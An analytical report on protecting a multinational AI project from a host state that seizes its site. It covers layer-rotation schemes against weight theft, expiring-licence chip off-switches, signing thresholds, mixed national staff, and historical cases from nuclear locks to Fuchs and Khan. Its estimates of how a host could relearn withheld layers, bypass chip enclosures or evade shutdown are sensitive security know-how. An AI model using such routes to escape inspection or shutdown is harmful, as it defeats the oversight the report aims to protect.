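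Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 40, so together they multiply by 120. The holder of the first layer picks a random number, say 2, multiplies its weight by it and tells the holder of the second layer to divide by it. The weights become 6 and 20, and the product is still 120. Later the two holders do the same with 5, and the weights become 30 and 4. A thief who copied the first layer when its weight was 6 and the second when its weight was 4 has a model that multiplies by 24 instead of 120.

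In a real model, the random number is a large random matrix. One holder multiplies its weights by the matrix, its neighbour multiplies its own by the inverse, and both then erase the matrix. In Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, each matrix has 2,048 rows and columns. The holders change every boundary between layers at regular intervals. Each layer depends on the boundaries on both sides, so a thief can't repair one boundary at a time.

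The changes add little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, the model took 3% longer to answer and used 10% more memory and 0.1% more bandwidth. Its answers stayed practically the same after ten thousand changes, provided that each holder kept a high-precision copy on disk. In tests with three versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the changes added 1.6% to training time, and the results matched ordinary training when the matrices preserved lengths.

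The group then tried to repair a stolen model, a version of Llama-3.2-1B in which no two neighbouring layers came from the same moment in training. At first it predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Retraining it to a moderate standard took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that standard from scratch. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) had set a higher goal, that extraction should take more computing than training from scratch. The group ran all its tests on a single machine, with a much smaller model than a joint project would build.

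The 60% figure does not apply to a host state, because the stitched model had mismatched layers throughout. A host that copied its own block on a single day would have layers that fit each other perfectly and would need to replace only the missing block. Long and colleagues did not measure what that would take.

Even needing 60% of the original training compute would not stop a state with enough chips. If training the model had taken as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, a tenth of the American stock of chips in early 2026, running at a third of peak speed, would do 60% of that work in about 10 days. A European host with a fifth of the continent's chips would need about eight weeks.

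### A host with half of the machines

Long and colleagues assume that any attacker controls a small fraction of the machines. They say that security weakens if a large part of the group is dishonest, and they give a formula for how fast it weakens.

The project divides the model into S stages, each a block of layers, and keeps R copies of every stage on different machines. It deals out the places at random. An attacker controls a fraction p of the machines. Whoever holds a stage during a change sees the matrix, so it can convert layers from one step to the next. The attacker can therefore combine pieces from any three consecutive steps. The chance that it holds every stage at some point during a given three steps is

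(1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ)ˢ

The table uses 30 stages, 10 copies of each stage, and one change every 30 seconds. The first two values are within the ranges the paper gives as likely.

| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance of a full set in any three steps | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 in a billion billion | about 3 in a trillion |
| 10% | 27% | practically certain |
| 50% | over 99.99% | practically certain |

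The design was not meant for a participant as large as a state. A host with half of the machines would have all the layers within a minute or two. If the project instead assigned places at random and never changed them, that host would still have a 97% chance of holding at least one copy of every stage from the first day.

The members of a joint project know each other, so they don't have to assign layers at random. They could give the American sites fixed layers and never let them run the others. The United States then could not collect a full set, but that protection would come from the split. The random matrices would add almost nothing against a host that already has a matching block. Two hosts working together could also copy their layers on the same day.

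The matrices would be more useful against outsiders. A foreign intelligence service that copied the Japanese layers in March and the German ones in June could not use them together. This is similar to refreshing the shares of a divided key. It takes little extra work, so a project that had split its layers for other reasons might adopt it anyway.

Long and colleagues warn that their method removes "the ability to inspect or disable model weights". No participant has the whole model, so none can study it for dangerous tendencies or shut it down alone. They suggest that participants monitor its behaviour together and publish continuous measurements. Long had earlier called the inability to shut a model down the "No-Off Problem", although he argued that open, shared development would reduce the risks of advanced AI overall.

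For a group of states, losing the ability to inspect the model would matter more than losing the ability to stop it. Members could keep the ability to stop it by making few copies of each stage, since any host could then halt it. But one member might secretly train the model to favour its own interests, and the others would want their experts to look for signs of this in the weights. To do so, they would have to bring the layers together in one place, which would then hold the full copy that the design was meant to prevent.

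### One indispensable layer in a watched site

A variation would leave almost all of the model with the hosts and keep one layer at a small site that all members watch. The hosts could not produce an answer without that layer. If a host seized its own site, the others would stop the watched site from serving that host.

If a trillion-weight model has 100 equal layers, a watched site that holds one layer would need only about 1% of the chips, or 1,000 in a project with 100,000. Inspectors from every member could live beside the hall and check each machine that entered or left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls shared infrastructure that all parties trust "a tall order", but a single small hall is easier to guard than a whole cluster. It should be in a country that hosts no other layers and has few chips of its own, because a host that seized it would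 then gain only a hundredth of the model. A second watched site in another country would keep the first site's host from holding up the whole project.

At the 20 kilobytes per token assumed earlier, a service that produced a million tokens per second would need 160 gigabits per second in each direction between the hosts and the watched site. If the two were 1,000 kilometres apart, the distance would add 10 milliseconds to each token. Asad and Grunseid's 229-billion-weight model ran at about 80 tokens per second for each of 32 users. The added delay would cut that to about 45, still much faster than people read.

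The closest system that anyone has measured is *SecureInfer* (2025), which keeps the sensitive parts of a model in a protected area of the main processor and runs the rest on an ordinary AI chip. It took about twice as long as running the whole model on the AI chip. Both parts were in one machine, so the test measured the slowdown from moving data in and out of the protected area, but not the effect of distance.

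The weak point is that the host could relearn the weights from the numbers that enter and leave each layer. A layer in this example has 10 billion weights, and the host would see 10,000 numbers enter it and 10,000 leave it for every token. After a million tokens, the host would have as many output numbers as there are unknown weights. A single eight-chip machine would process that many tokens in about seven minutes at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured. Working out the layer from these records would still take a lot of training, but the host could collect them for months before it seized anything.

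The members could make this harder by putting the last layer in the watched site and sending the answers straight to the users. The hosts would then see the model's inputs but not its outputs. But ordinary text contains the correct next word for any passage, so a host could keep its 99 layers fixed and train a new last layer on public text. Because the host would already have 99% of the model, this would probably take a small fraction of the original training compute.

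Keeping ten or twenty layers in the watched site would make them harder for the host to relearn, but the site would then need 10% or 20% of the chips and would start to resemble the large national sites whose seizure the members fear. Stronger encryption of a single layer does not help, because the host learns from the layer's inputs and outputs. Nobody appears to have measured how much delay one missing layer would cause in a model of this size.

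## How could the other members disable a site that its host has seized?

A host that has seized a site and read the weights still needs working chips, so the other members could try to switch the chips off. MacAskill's plan, published through Forethought, gives the founders shutdown switches but does not describe how the switches would work. The obvious design, a command that the founders send over the network, would probably fail because the host controls the building and can cut the fibre before it sends in the police. The chips would keep calculating, since they don't need a connection abroad.

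Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that a chip's owner can always block a "stop" signal, and argue that the only reliable remote off-switch is therefore a licence that expires. Each chip runs only while it has a valid licence, which the other members renew regularly. If the host cuts the connection, it stops receiving renewals, and its chips stop running when their licences expire.

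### Chips that need fresh permission

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how manufacturers could build this into a chip.

1. The chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one does a minor but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the members.
3. The members sign the number and return it as a licence. An old licence is useless, because the block accepts only a signature on its latest number.
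4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working, and the chip's results become worthless.

The members could sign together under a threshold scheme, so that no single government holds the whole signing key. Each chip stores only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so a host could not get the signing key by taking a chip apart.

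The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a host that unplugged the machines to move them to a laboratory would need new licences to run them again.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. To unlock a chip, the host would have to bypass most of its blocks without damaging nearby circuits, and repeat this for each chip. Stealing the weights is easier, because a host that breaks into one chip may be able to read the whole model. The members could therefore disable a seized site more reliably than they could keep its weights secret.

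The length of each licence determines how much computing the host can do before the chips stop. Suppose the project has 160,000 H100-equivalents, half of them in the United States and 10,000 in each of the other eight founding countries. At a third of peak speed, the 80,000 American chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, three times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. In three days, they could perform about a tenth of that estimate. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection. If they couldn't repair it, the members could send licences by satellite or on a storage device.

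### What manufacturers can build today

Petrie's security blocks are a proposed design that manufacturers could add only to future chips. He is mainly concerned with a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars, and he treats a government that openly tries to unlock its chips as a harder case.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), proposed by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that inspects everything going in and out. This processor could stop the chip from working without a licence. It could also encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, so that only chips the members had named could read them. The host would then be unable to run a copy on its other machines.

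If somebody tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists several ways to destroy a chip, including a stored electrical charge that burns out the circuits, tiny fuses throughout the chip, and a layer of reactive material that melts it. Engineers could add the stored charge to existing designs, but the fuses would have to be part of the chip from the start.

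FlexHEG's designers kept the self-destruct mechanism separate from the licence system so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The members could let the licences for the chips in a seized site expire, but they could not make the chips self-destruct. That would happen only if the host tried to open them.

Some of the hardware for this already exists. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists four sealed devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American standard for such enclosures. They protect small security processors, not leading AI chips, which give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each. According to the report, states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. A host would have to pay that cost for each of 80,000 devices to recover all its chips.

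Chip makers have had little reason to improve security quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that leading AI chips lack a section dedicated solely to security, and that fixing security flaws can delay a product's release. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

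The members would also have to trust whoever made the lock. If the United States hosted a site full of American chips, its partners would worry about a hidden way to bypass the licences. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each side could make the enclosures for the other side's chips, so that both would want them to be strong. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand devices, chosen at random. If a manufacturer had rigged 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. They would almost certainly pick one if all 80,000 were rigged, but a host that wanted only the weights could rig a single device, probably without being caught.

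### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have already used locks so that someone could hold a weapon without being able to use it. In the early 1960s, the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe. American officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon", according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks, which became known as permissive action links. Bellovin (2004) describes these as cryptographic combination locks and says the allies were the original reason for them.

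The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order and a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims for the weapon locks: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops, and making a weapon useless to a foreign power that seized it. He thought the available locks would help prevent unauthorised use, but could not fully achieve the last aim until engineers developed a way for a weapon to destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

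Kennedy chose the broadest option, which put locks on every weapon sent to NATO forces, including American forces. The estimated cost was about $23 million, and installation would take until August 1964. Designers later added mechanisms that wreck the weapon if somebody tampers with it. Bellovin quotes one designer who compared bypassing a lock to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The details are secret, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the locks would resist a government with months to work on them.

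Only one government owned these locks. Wiesner noted that the codes could be held at any level of command, and that headquarters could give them to the American officer guarding the weapon if necessary. The weapon would then be as easy to use as it was without the lock. In a joint AI project, several governments need to hold the code, and none of them should be able to give it to the host's staff for convenience.

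A weapon also needs its code at most once, whereas AI chips run all day. If the members had to unlock the chips only once, the host could use them from then on, so the permission has to expire.

### How many members should be able to stop a site?

MacAskill leaves open how many founders it would take to use the switches. With expiring licences, that number depends on how many signatures a renewal needs. If it needs all nine, any one founder can stop a site by refusing to sign, but if it needs six, four founders have to refuse.

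A rule that lets any founder act makes seizure very risky for the host, but it also makes mistakes likely. A founder might refuse to sign because of a false intelligence report, a change of government or an unrelated dispute. If each founder has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%

or almost 9% a year. Over ten years, it is about 60%.

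Requiring more refusals reduces this risk, but increases the risk that too few founders will act when a host really seizes a site. The last column of the table assumes that the host always signs for itself and that each of the other eight founders has a 70% chance of refusing. Some might not refuse because they fear retaliation, depend on the host for defence, or disagree that a seizure has taken place.

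| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the site | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that the founders stop a real seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8.6% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 290 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 12,000 | 99% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 830,000 | 94% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 12 billion | 55% |

Requiring two refusals instead of one cuts wrongful stops about 25-fold and barely weakens the switch. Requiring three also looks reasonable. The smallest probabilities in the table are too low, because several founders could believe the same false report, and the allies of a powerful host might all give in together. Even so, giving every founder its own switch seems a poor choice.

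Another flaw in that rule, which Aarne and Petrie warn about, is that a state could secretly find a way around the locks on its own chips, then refuse to sign renewals for everyone else's. If renewals needed all nine signatures, the United States could seize its site and shut down the other eight founders' chips on the same day. If they needed eight, it would have to persuade one other member to refuse too. In Aarne and Petrie's own design, all the main governments must approve a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the current ones, so no single government can block an extension.

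The damage from a false alarm also depends on what the switch does. If a licence expires, the project loses a few days of work, and the founders can restart the chips by signing again. Destroyed chips could take months or years to replace. A project that used expiring licences could therefore tolerate far more mistakes than one that used explosives or burnt-out circuits.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a fallback for when a licence expires. The chips could no longer train new models but could still do a short list of approved work, such as running a model that the members had already accepted. This would protect hospitals and companies that rely on the project. It would also benefit a host that had seized the site, and the designers expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

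### If each founder controls the chips it owns

Under Finnveden's variant, each founder could destroy only its own chips, so a false alarm would do less harm. If Japan wrongly destroyed its 10,000 chips, the project would lose about 6% of its compute and could continue on the rest. How much the variant would help against a seizure depends on where the chips are.

Suppose Japan's chips are in Japan when the United States seizes the American site. If Japan destroyed them, the United States would still have all 80,000 of its chips, and the other founders would have 70,000 instead of 80,000. The American share of the surviving chips would rise from 50% to 53%. If all eight partners destroyed their chips, the United States would have the only ones left. A partner would have reason to destroy its own chips only if the seizer were about to capture its site too.

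If the United States seized a site holding Japan's 10,000 chips, destroying them would disable an eighth of the site. The founders could make it possible to disable more of a seized site by placing many of their chips in each other's countries. But the United States would then own chips abroad, and could destroy those in return.

The table shows how many chips each side could still use after the United States seized its site and every owner disabled its chips on the other side's territory.

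| Arrangement | Chips left to the United States | Chips left to the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| No switches | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Enough founders can stop the seized site | 0 | 80,000 |
| Each founder's chips are at home | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Half of each side's chips are on the other's territory | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| All of each side's chips are on the other's territory | 0 | 0 |

If members keep their chips at home, the result is the same as having no switches. If they host each other's chips, a seizure hurts the host but hurts its partners just as much. Only a shared switch over the seized site punishes the host without destroying the other members' compute. Finnveden's variant still needs expiring licences for chips abroad, because a host that can block a "stop" signal can also block an owner's order to destroy the chips.

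### The incentive to move first

A shutdown switch can make a crisis more dangerous if one side gains by acting early. If the switch works by a "stop" command, the partners would want to send it before the host cut the line, and the host would want to cut the line first. Each government would have to decide quickly, with poor information, and its preparations might convince the other side to act.

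Expiring licences relieve the partners of this pressure. They have until the next renewal to check whether a seizure has really happened, and they can refuse to sign if it has. The host would gain most by seizing the site just after a renewal, but with three-day licences it would get only three days of computing.

Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of whether a government would break an AI agreement. It gives keeping the agreement a value of 1, and both catastrophe and losing the race a value of 0. The value of breaking it first is

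value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning

If winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, the result is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.01, so the government would gain almost nothing by breaking the agreement.

In a joint project, a working switch would lower a seizer's chance of winning. If that chance were 60%, seizure would be worth 0.81, and the host would do better to leave the site alone. But if the host also thought there was a 25% chance that its partners would wrongly shut it out, staying would be worth only 0.75, and seizure would again be the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the founders need to make wrongful stops rare. A host that trusts its partners not to misuse the switch has less reason to seize the site.

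The switch also reduces each member's independence. In June 2026, American officials cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models with a letter. If European chips needed an American signature every three days, officials could have cut off European users by refusing to sign. Members that want equal copies mainly to avoid exclusion would have reason to reject licences on their own sites, even though licensing would protect them from a seizure elsewhere.

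### What the seizer would still have

If the United States seized its site and the founders stopped all 80,000 chips by refusing to renew the licences, the American government would still have the building, power supply and cooling, and could install other chips. The country has far more than 80,000 AI chips outside the project.

Even if the other members disabled the site's chips, the host government could still use the joint model on other machines if it could read the weights. If the training was data-parallel and the site held a readable copy, the government could move the model within hours, losing money and some time but keeping the capability. If the weights were readable only inside named chips, it would first have to break into one of those chips. That would give the other members more time, perhaps months, or much less if the host's own companies designed the chips.

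The other founders would keep their 80,000 chips and any copies of the weights on their own territory. They could continue the project, but the seizing host could run the same model on many more machines. The switch would be much more effective against a small host with few other chips, such as New Zealand. MacAskill intended the switches mainly to restrain the United States, the founder best able to replace the disabled chips.

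## What does a multinational staff on each site protect, and what does it expose?

The founders can refuse to renew a site's licences only if they know that its host has broken the agreement, and they might not notice if a host secretly copied the weights. The members could therefore post their own people at every site. But those people would work under the host's law, and some of them might steal the weights themselves.

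### Witnesses, co-signers and hostages

Foreign staff can protect a project in two ways. As witnesses, they notice a theft or a seizure and raise the alarm. As co-signers, they can block a sensitive act, such as opening the weights, by refusing to take part. But they are also subject to the host's law, and the host can expel them, forbid them to talk to their governments or arrest them.

A host country can remove the foreign staff who serve as witnesses at a site without using police. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a regulation can bar foreign engineers from their own workplace. The June 2026 order did this to Anthropic's foreign employees, and *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company has many.

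National staff may be unable to contact their governments in a crisis, so a missed report should count as an alarm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which covers a project run by the US government alone, recommends required reports at regular intervals. In a joint project, each national team could send a signed message home every day. If the host detained the team, the message would not arrive, and with three-day licences the founders would usually know before the next renewal. The host might force someone to send the message, so each team would also need a code word to signal coercion.

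Witnesses have to be on the site, but co-signers often don't. A founder's key holder can send its part of a threshold decryption from the founder's capital, out of the host's reach, whereas ICANN's card holders have to travel to the operator's building.

| Job | What foreign staff could notice | Whether their refusal stops the host | What they could steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | Unusual copying, altered software | Only if the machines reject commands from one country alone | Weights and code |
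| Physical access | Missing machines, strangers in the hall | No, if the host uses force | A drive or a chip |
| Key holding | Requests to open the weights | Yes, while the weights are locked | A key share |
| Approval of training runs | Undeclared runs, suspicious training data | Only if the chips need the members' licences | Training methods |

Administrators matter most, because they may be able to copy the weights without opening a single door. A common safeguard is to require two people for any sensitive command. Suppose a site has 180 administrators, 20 from each of nine founders, and one person in a thousand would steal. The chance that the site employs at least one thief is

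1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ = 16%

The chance that it employs at least two is 1.4%, and the two would still have to find each other.

Requiring two people to approve copying does little to stop the host, whose government could order two of its 20 citizens on the staff to approve it. The software would have to require approval from two member states. The host must also be unable to rewrite the software, so the founders would want to approve its fingerprint before releasing any keys.

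A foreign reviewer could read the code and data for a training run before it starts and object if, for example, the run seemed designed to make the model favour the host. The host could go ahead anyway, but it would risk losing its licences at the next renewal.

### Seven navies on one destroyer

In the early 1960s, the American government proposed that NATO members jointly own a nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force. It would have 25 ships built like merchant vessels, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. Every ship would have a crew from several countries, partly so that no ally could treat a ship as its own.

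The US Navy tested a multinational crew on a guided-missile destroyer, the USS Claude V. Ricketts, from June 1964 to the end of 1965. The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* describes how it worked. About half the crew came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey, and the rest, ten officers and 164 sailors, were American. The foreign sailors trained at home and in American schools, then spent several weeks working beside the Americans they would replace. Everyone spoke English on duty and bunked by division rather than nationality. On a typical watch, an Italian officer was in charge of the bridge, with a Dutch deputy and a German at the helm.

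The captain handled discipline together with the senior officer from the offender's country. No country was supposed to provide more than 40% of any department, but that limit cannot have applied to the Americans, who made up about half the crew. The captain and his second-in-command were also American.

Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, said the trial had shown that men of different nations could handle a complex ship smoothly. The captain, Thomas Fortson, told reporters the same in July 1965 (The Press, *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”*, 1965). Both had an interest in a good result, but the historian Andrew Priest also calls the trial a considerable success in *In Common Cause* (2005). He adds that crewing a ship this way has inherent long-term disadvantages.

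The trial did not test what would happen if the crew's governments disagreed about what the ship should do. Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in the summer of 1964, but the ship was not involved. A year later, The Press listed six nationalities on board, none of them Turkish, so the Turkish sailors may have gone home by then.

By that time the fleet had been shelved despite the crew's success. France opposed the plan, Britain's new Labour government wanted a different arrangement, and the Soviet Union objected to any West German share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964. The United States had also meant to keep a veto over firing the missiles, so the allies would have paid for weapons they could not use without Washington's consent.

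### When Germany took its crews off the aircraft

A real disagreement has tested the mixed crews of NATO's AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct other aircraft in flight. In 2011 NATO owned 17 of them, based at Geilenkirchen in Germany. According to *Parlamentsarmee und Bündnisfähigkeit* (2013), a study from the Berlin research institute SWP, 15 nations supplied the staff and Germans held about a third of the posts.

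The dispute began in 2003, when NATO sent four of the aircraft to Turkey in the weeks before the American invasion of Iraq. A German opposition party asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government seek parliament's approval. The government replied that the aircraft could no longer do their job if it had to withdraw its crews. The court declined to intervene immediately, but its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* held that parliament must approve a deployment if there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. The Germans on board were under NATO command, but whether they could fly still depended on German law.

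In March 2011, Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya. When NATO took on the operation, Germany withdrew 60 to 70 airmen from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean, according to the Atlantic Council's *Germany withdraws its forces in the Mediterranean from NATO command*. Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle explained in an interview published by the German Federal Foreign Office that directing combat from the aircraft would be direct military involvement. Several other allies also stayed out of the fighting, but SWP found that only Germany pulled its people off the aircraft.

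The AWACS aircraft flew over Libya without their German crew members. NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011) reports more than 26,500 flights over seven months, with AWACS directing all NATO aircraft over Libya. Germany helped to fill the gap by freeing other crews from Afghanistan. On 25 March its parliament voted by 407 to 113 to send up to 300 soldiers for AWACS flights there, according to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011).

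A commission of the Bundestag, the German parliament, later concluded that the fleet could keep flying for a short time without its German crews but could hardly sustain a longer operation. A member that supplies a third of the staff can therefore make a long operation hard to sustain by leaving, but it cannot stop one immediately. Libya was a mild test, because Germany didn't try to block the operation or close the base on its own territory.

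Foreign engineers who walked out of an AI site would have less effect if the host had a large AI industry. The United States could replace them from its own companies within days, whereas New Zealand might struggle. A walkout would hurt the host most during a long training run, when engineers are needed to diagnose faults and the model is not yet worth seizing. A finished model can answer questions with far fewer people.

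A rule that requires staff from several countries can also stop a project that nobody has seized. If the members used their model to choose targets in a war, one parliament might order its engineers home, just as German law could require Germany to withdraw its soldiers. The Bundestag commission found that no NATO or EU country was willing to commit by treaty to keeping its people available. The founders of an AI project should expect the same reluctance and let a willing member's staff fill an empty post.

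### What the British scientists took home

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project, though the United States later shut them out. Fakley's *The British Mission* (1983) counts 19 at the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans placed them in existing groups. Six led joint groups and a seventh led a section. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that squeeze a bomb's core evenly from all sides.

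The British staff's work gave Britain little leverage over the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, praised their contribution but said the United States could have managed without them. Britain had been in a stronger position in 1941, when its research was ahead and President Roosevelt suggested a joint project, but it showed no enthusiasm. A year later the minister in charge was calling Britain's early work "a dwindling asset", as Andrew Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Partners in an AI project would likewise do best to settle the terms while the host still needs their engineers.

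In the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the bomb against others without the other's consent. But this was only a promise between governments, and no British scientist held anything the weapon needed to work. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which made passing on "restricted data" punishable by death. The American government believed the act had replaced the wartime agreements. It had not yet told Congress that Britain had a right of consent, and a new arrangement later cancelled that right.

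The scientists kept the knowledge they had gained before the act. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one on 3 October 1952. William Penney, who had calculated the height at which the bombs should explode over Japan, led the weapons work. Fakley, a British defence official, writes that the programme would have taken a very different course without the wartime collaboration. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons had developed in remarkably similar ways.

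The mission's contribution is hard to separate from what Britain already knew, since British scientists had set out the steps to a uranium bomb in 1941. The Americans also kept British scientists out of the groups that prepared plutonium, which may have slowed Britain down but did not stop it from using plutonium in its first bomb.

Britain's six years included building reactors and factories. That would be far too slow for a state shut out of an AI project, but a member that already had enough chips could start training as soon as its engineers came home with their knowledge of the data, the code and the mistakes to avoid. A member without chips would gain much less from its engineers.

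The engineers' knowledge of the method helps every member continue after a seizure in an equal-copy design, but it weakens the lock in a joint-lock design, because engineers who know the whole method could help their government train a similar model without the other members' consent. The project could restrict what they see, as Groves did, but then they would be less able to report what happens in the areas closed to them.

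### Fuchs and Khan

Klaus Fuchs was one of the 19 British scientists at Los Alamos, and he passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on his British security clearance. His confession in 1950 ended the remaining hope of a joint Anglo-American programme. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected the following year. He had never worked in the laboratory, which suggests that a joint project should vet the officials who oversee it as carefully as its engineers.

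Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium-enrichment company, lost centrifuge designs through a subcontractor. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. According to EFSAS (2021), a research group on South Asia, he made unauthorised visits to the enrichment plant at Almelo. In 1975 he took centrifuge blueprints to Pakistan, along with contact details for nearly a hundred companies in related fields. Pakistan used them to start the programme that produced its bomb material, and Khan's network later sold the technology to other countries.

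Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, saw some of this happen. In *Ex-colleague spills beans on A Q Khan* (Bhatia, 2004), he described how Khan had taken blueprints and classified parts. Veerman said he had warned his employer at the time, without effect. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group, says the authorities failed to act despite strong signs. A Dutch court later sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but only for two letters asking a former colleague about components, and an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point.

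Khan was not a citizen of any of the three partner countries, so his case provides little evidence about the danger of employing each other's nationals. It is better evidence about subcontractors, of which an AI site would have many, from cooling engineers to network installers. Veerman's employer and the Dutch state both had reasons to avoid a scandal, so foreign staff at an AI site should report suspicions directly to their own governments as well as to the site's director.

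Insiders of any nationality may need money. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes a retired German engineer who felt he had to keep consulting because his son might lose his house. He phoned an employee of another German firm to ask for a drawing of parts of a machine that made rocket components, but the employee refused.

### Who vets the staff

MacAskill worries that a joint project would have weaker information security than a purely American one because it involves more countries. But Forethought counts security as a possible advantage of a joint project over private companies, since governments might protect the model better. MacAskill also hopes that an international project would make talented Americans more willing to accept strict security rules.

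Each extra member adds staff vetted by another government, and one government's careless vetting can account for most of the risk. Suppose eight founders each send 20 people to a site, and one in every 2,000 people they clear is a thief. The chance that the site employs at least one thief is 7.7%. If a ninth member also sends 20 people, but one in every 100 people it clears is a thief, the chance rises to 24%.

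The founders could respond by letting the host vet all staff, but that would give the host a say in who watches it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has had this problem because its agreements let a state object to particular inspectors. In 2023, Iran used that right to bar several of the most experienced inspectors. If each government vetted only its own people, the host would not have this power, but it might have to admit another spy like Fuchs.

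A compromise would let any founder reject up to a fixed number of named people each year, while the sending state chose the replacements. The host could then turn away a suspected spy but could not keep the post empty. The five English-speaking founders already share intelligence, which would make joint vetting easier, but vetting can still miss spies, as Britain's did with Fuchs and Maclean.

The project can also limit what most of its foreign staff could steal, for example by using chips that hide the weights from administrators. Inspectors need even less access than engineers, because they can count machines, watch the doors and check the signed reports of which software is running without seeing the weights or the training code. If the members feared seizure more than exclusion, they could post inspectors at every site and keep the number of foreign engineers small, but they would then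 learn much less about building the next model.

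## What happens to a divided project when its members fall out?

Members of a joint AI project could fall out without any use of force, for example if a government leaves after an election or two groups disagree about how to use the model. The histories of Ukraine's inherited warheads, two European uranium companies and the banking network SWIFT offer evidence about who keeps what in such a dispute.

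### Warheads in Ukraine, launch authority in Moscow

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four new states. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 4,500 in Ukraine, then the third-largest arsenal in the world. By May 1992 the military had moved the short-range weapons to Russia. About 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers remained in Ukraine.

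After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine and Russia each held part of what was needed to use the nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers guarded the stored warheads, but only the Russian president had the briefcase that could authorise a launch. The presidents of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were supposed to decide on any launch together, over a special telephone line. But *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports an alleged secret decree that let President Boris Yeltsin skip the call in an emergency. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Anxious to Take Over Nuclear Arsenal*, the commander of the supposedly joint forces all but admitted that his control was not real.

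Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a button to block any missile launch from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 the head of a company that designed missile guidance systems confirmed to him that engineers could not add one without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk settled for a spoken code that he shared with the general commanding the missiles, who was to ignore any order from Moscow that lacked it. This veto depended on the general's loyalty and was never tested in a crisis.

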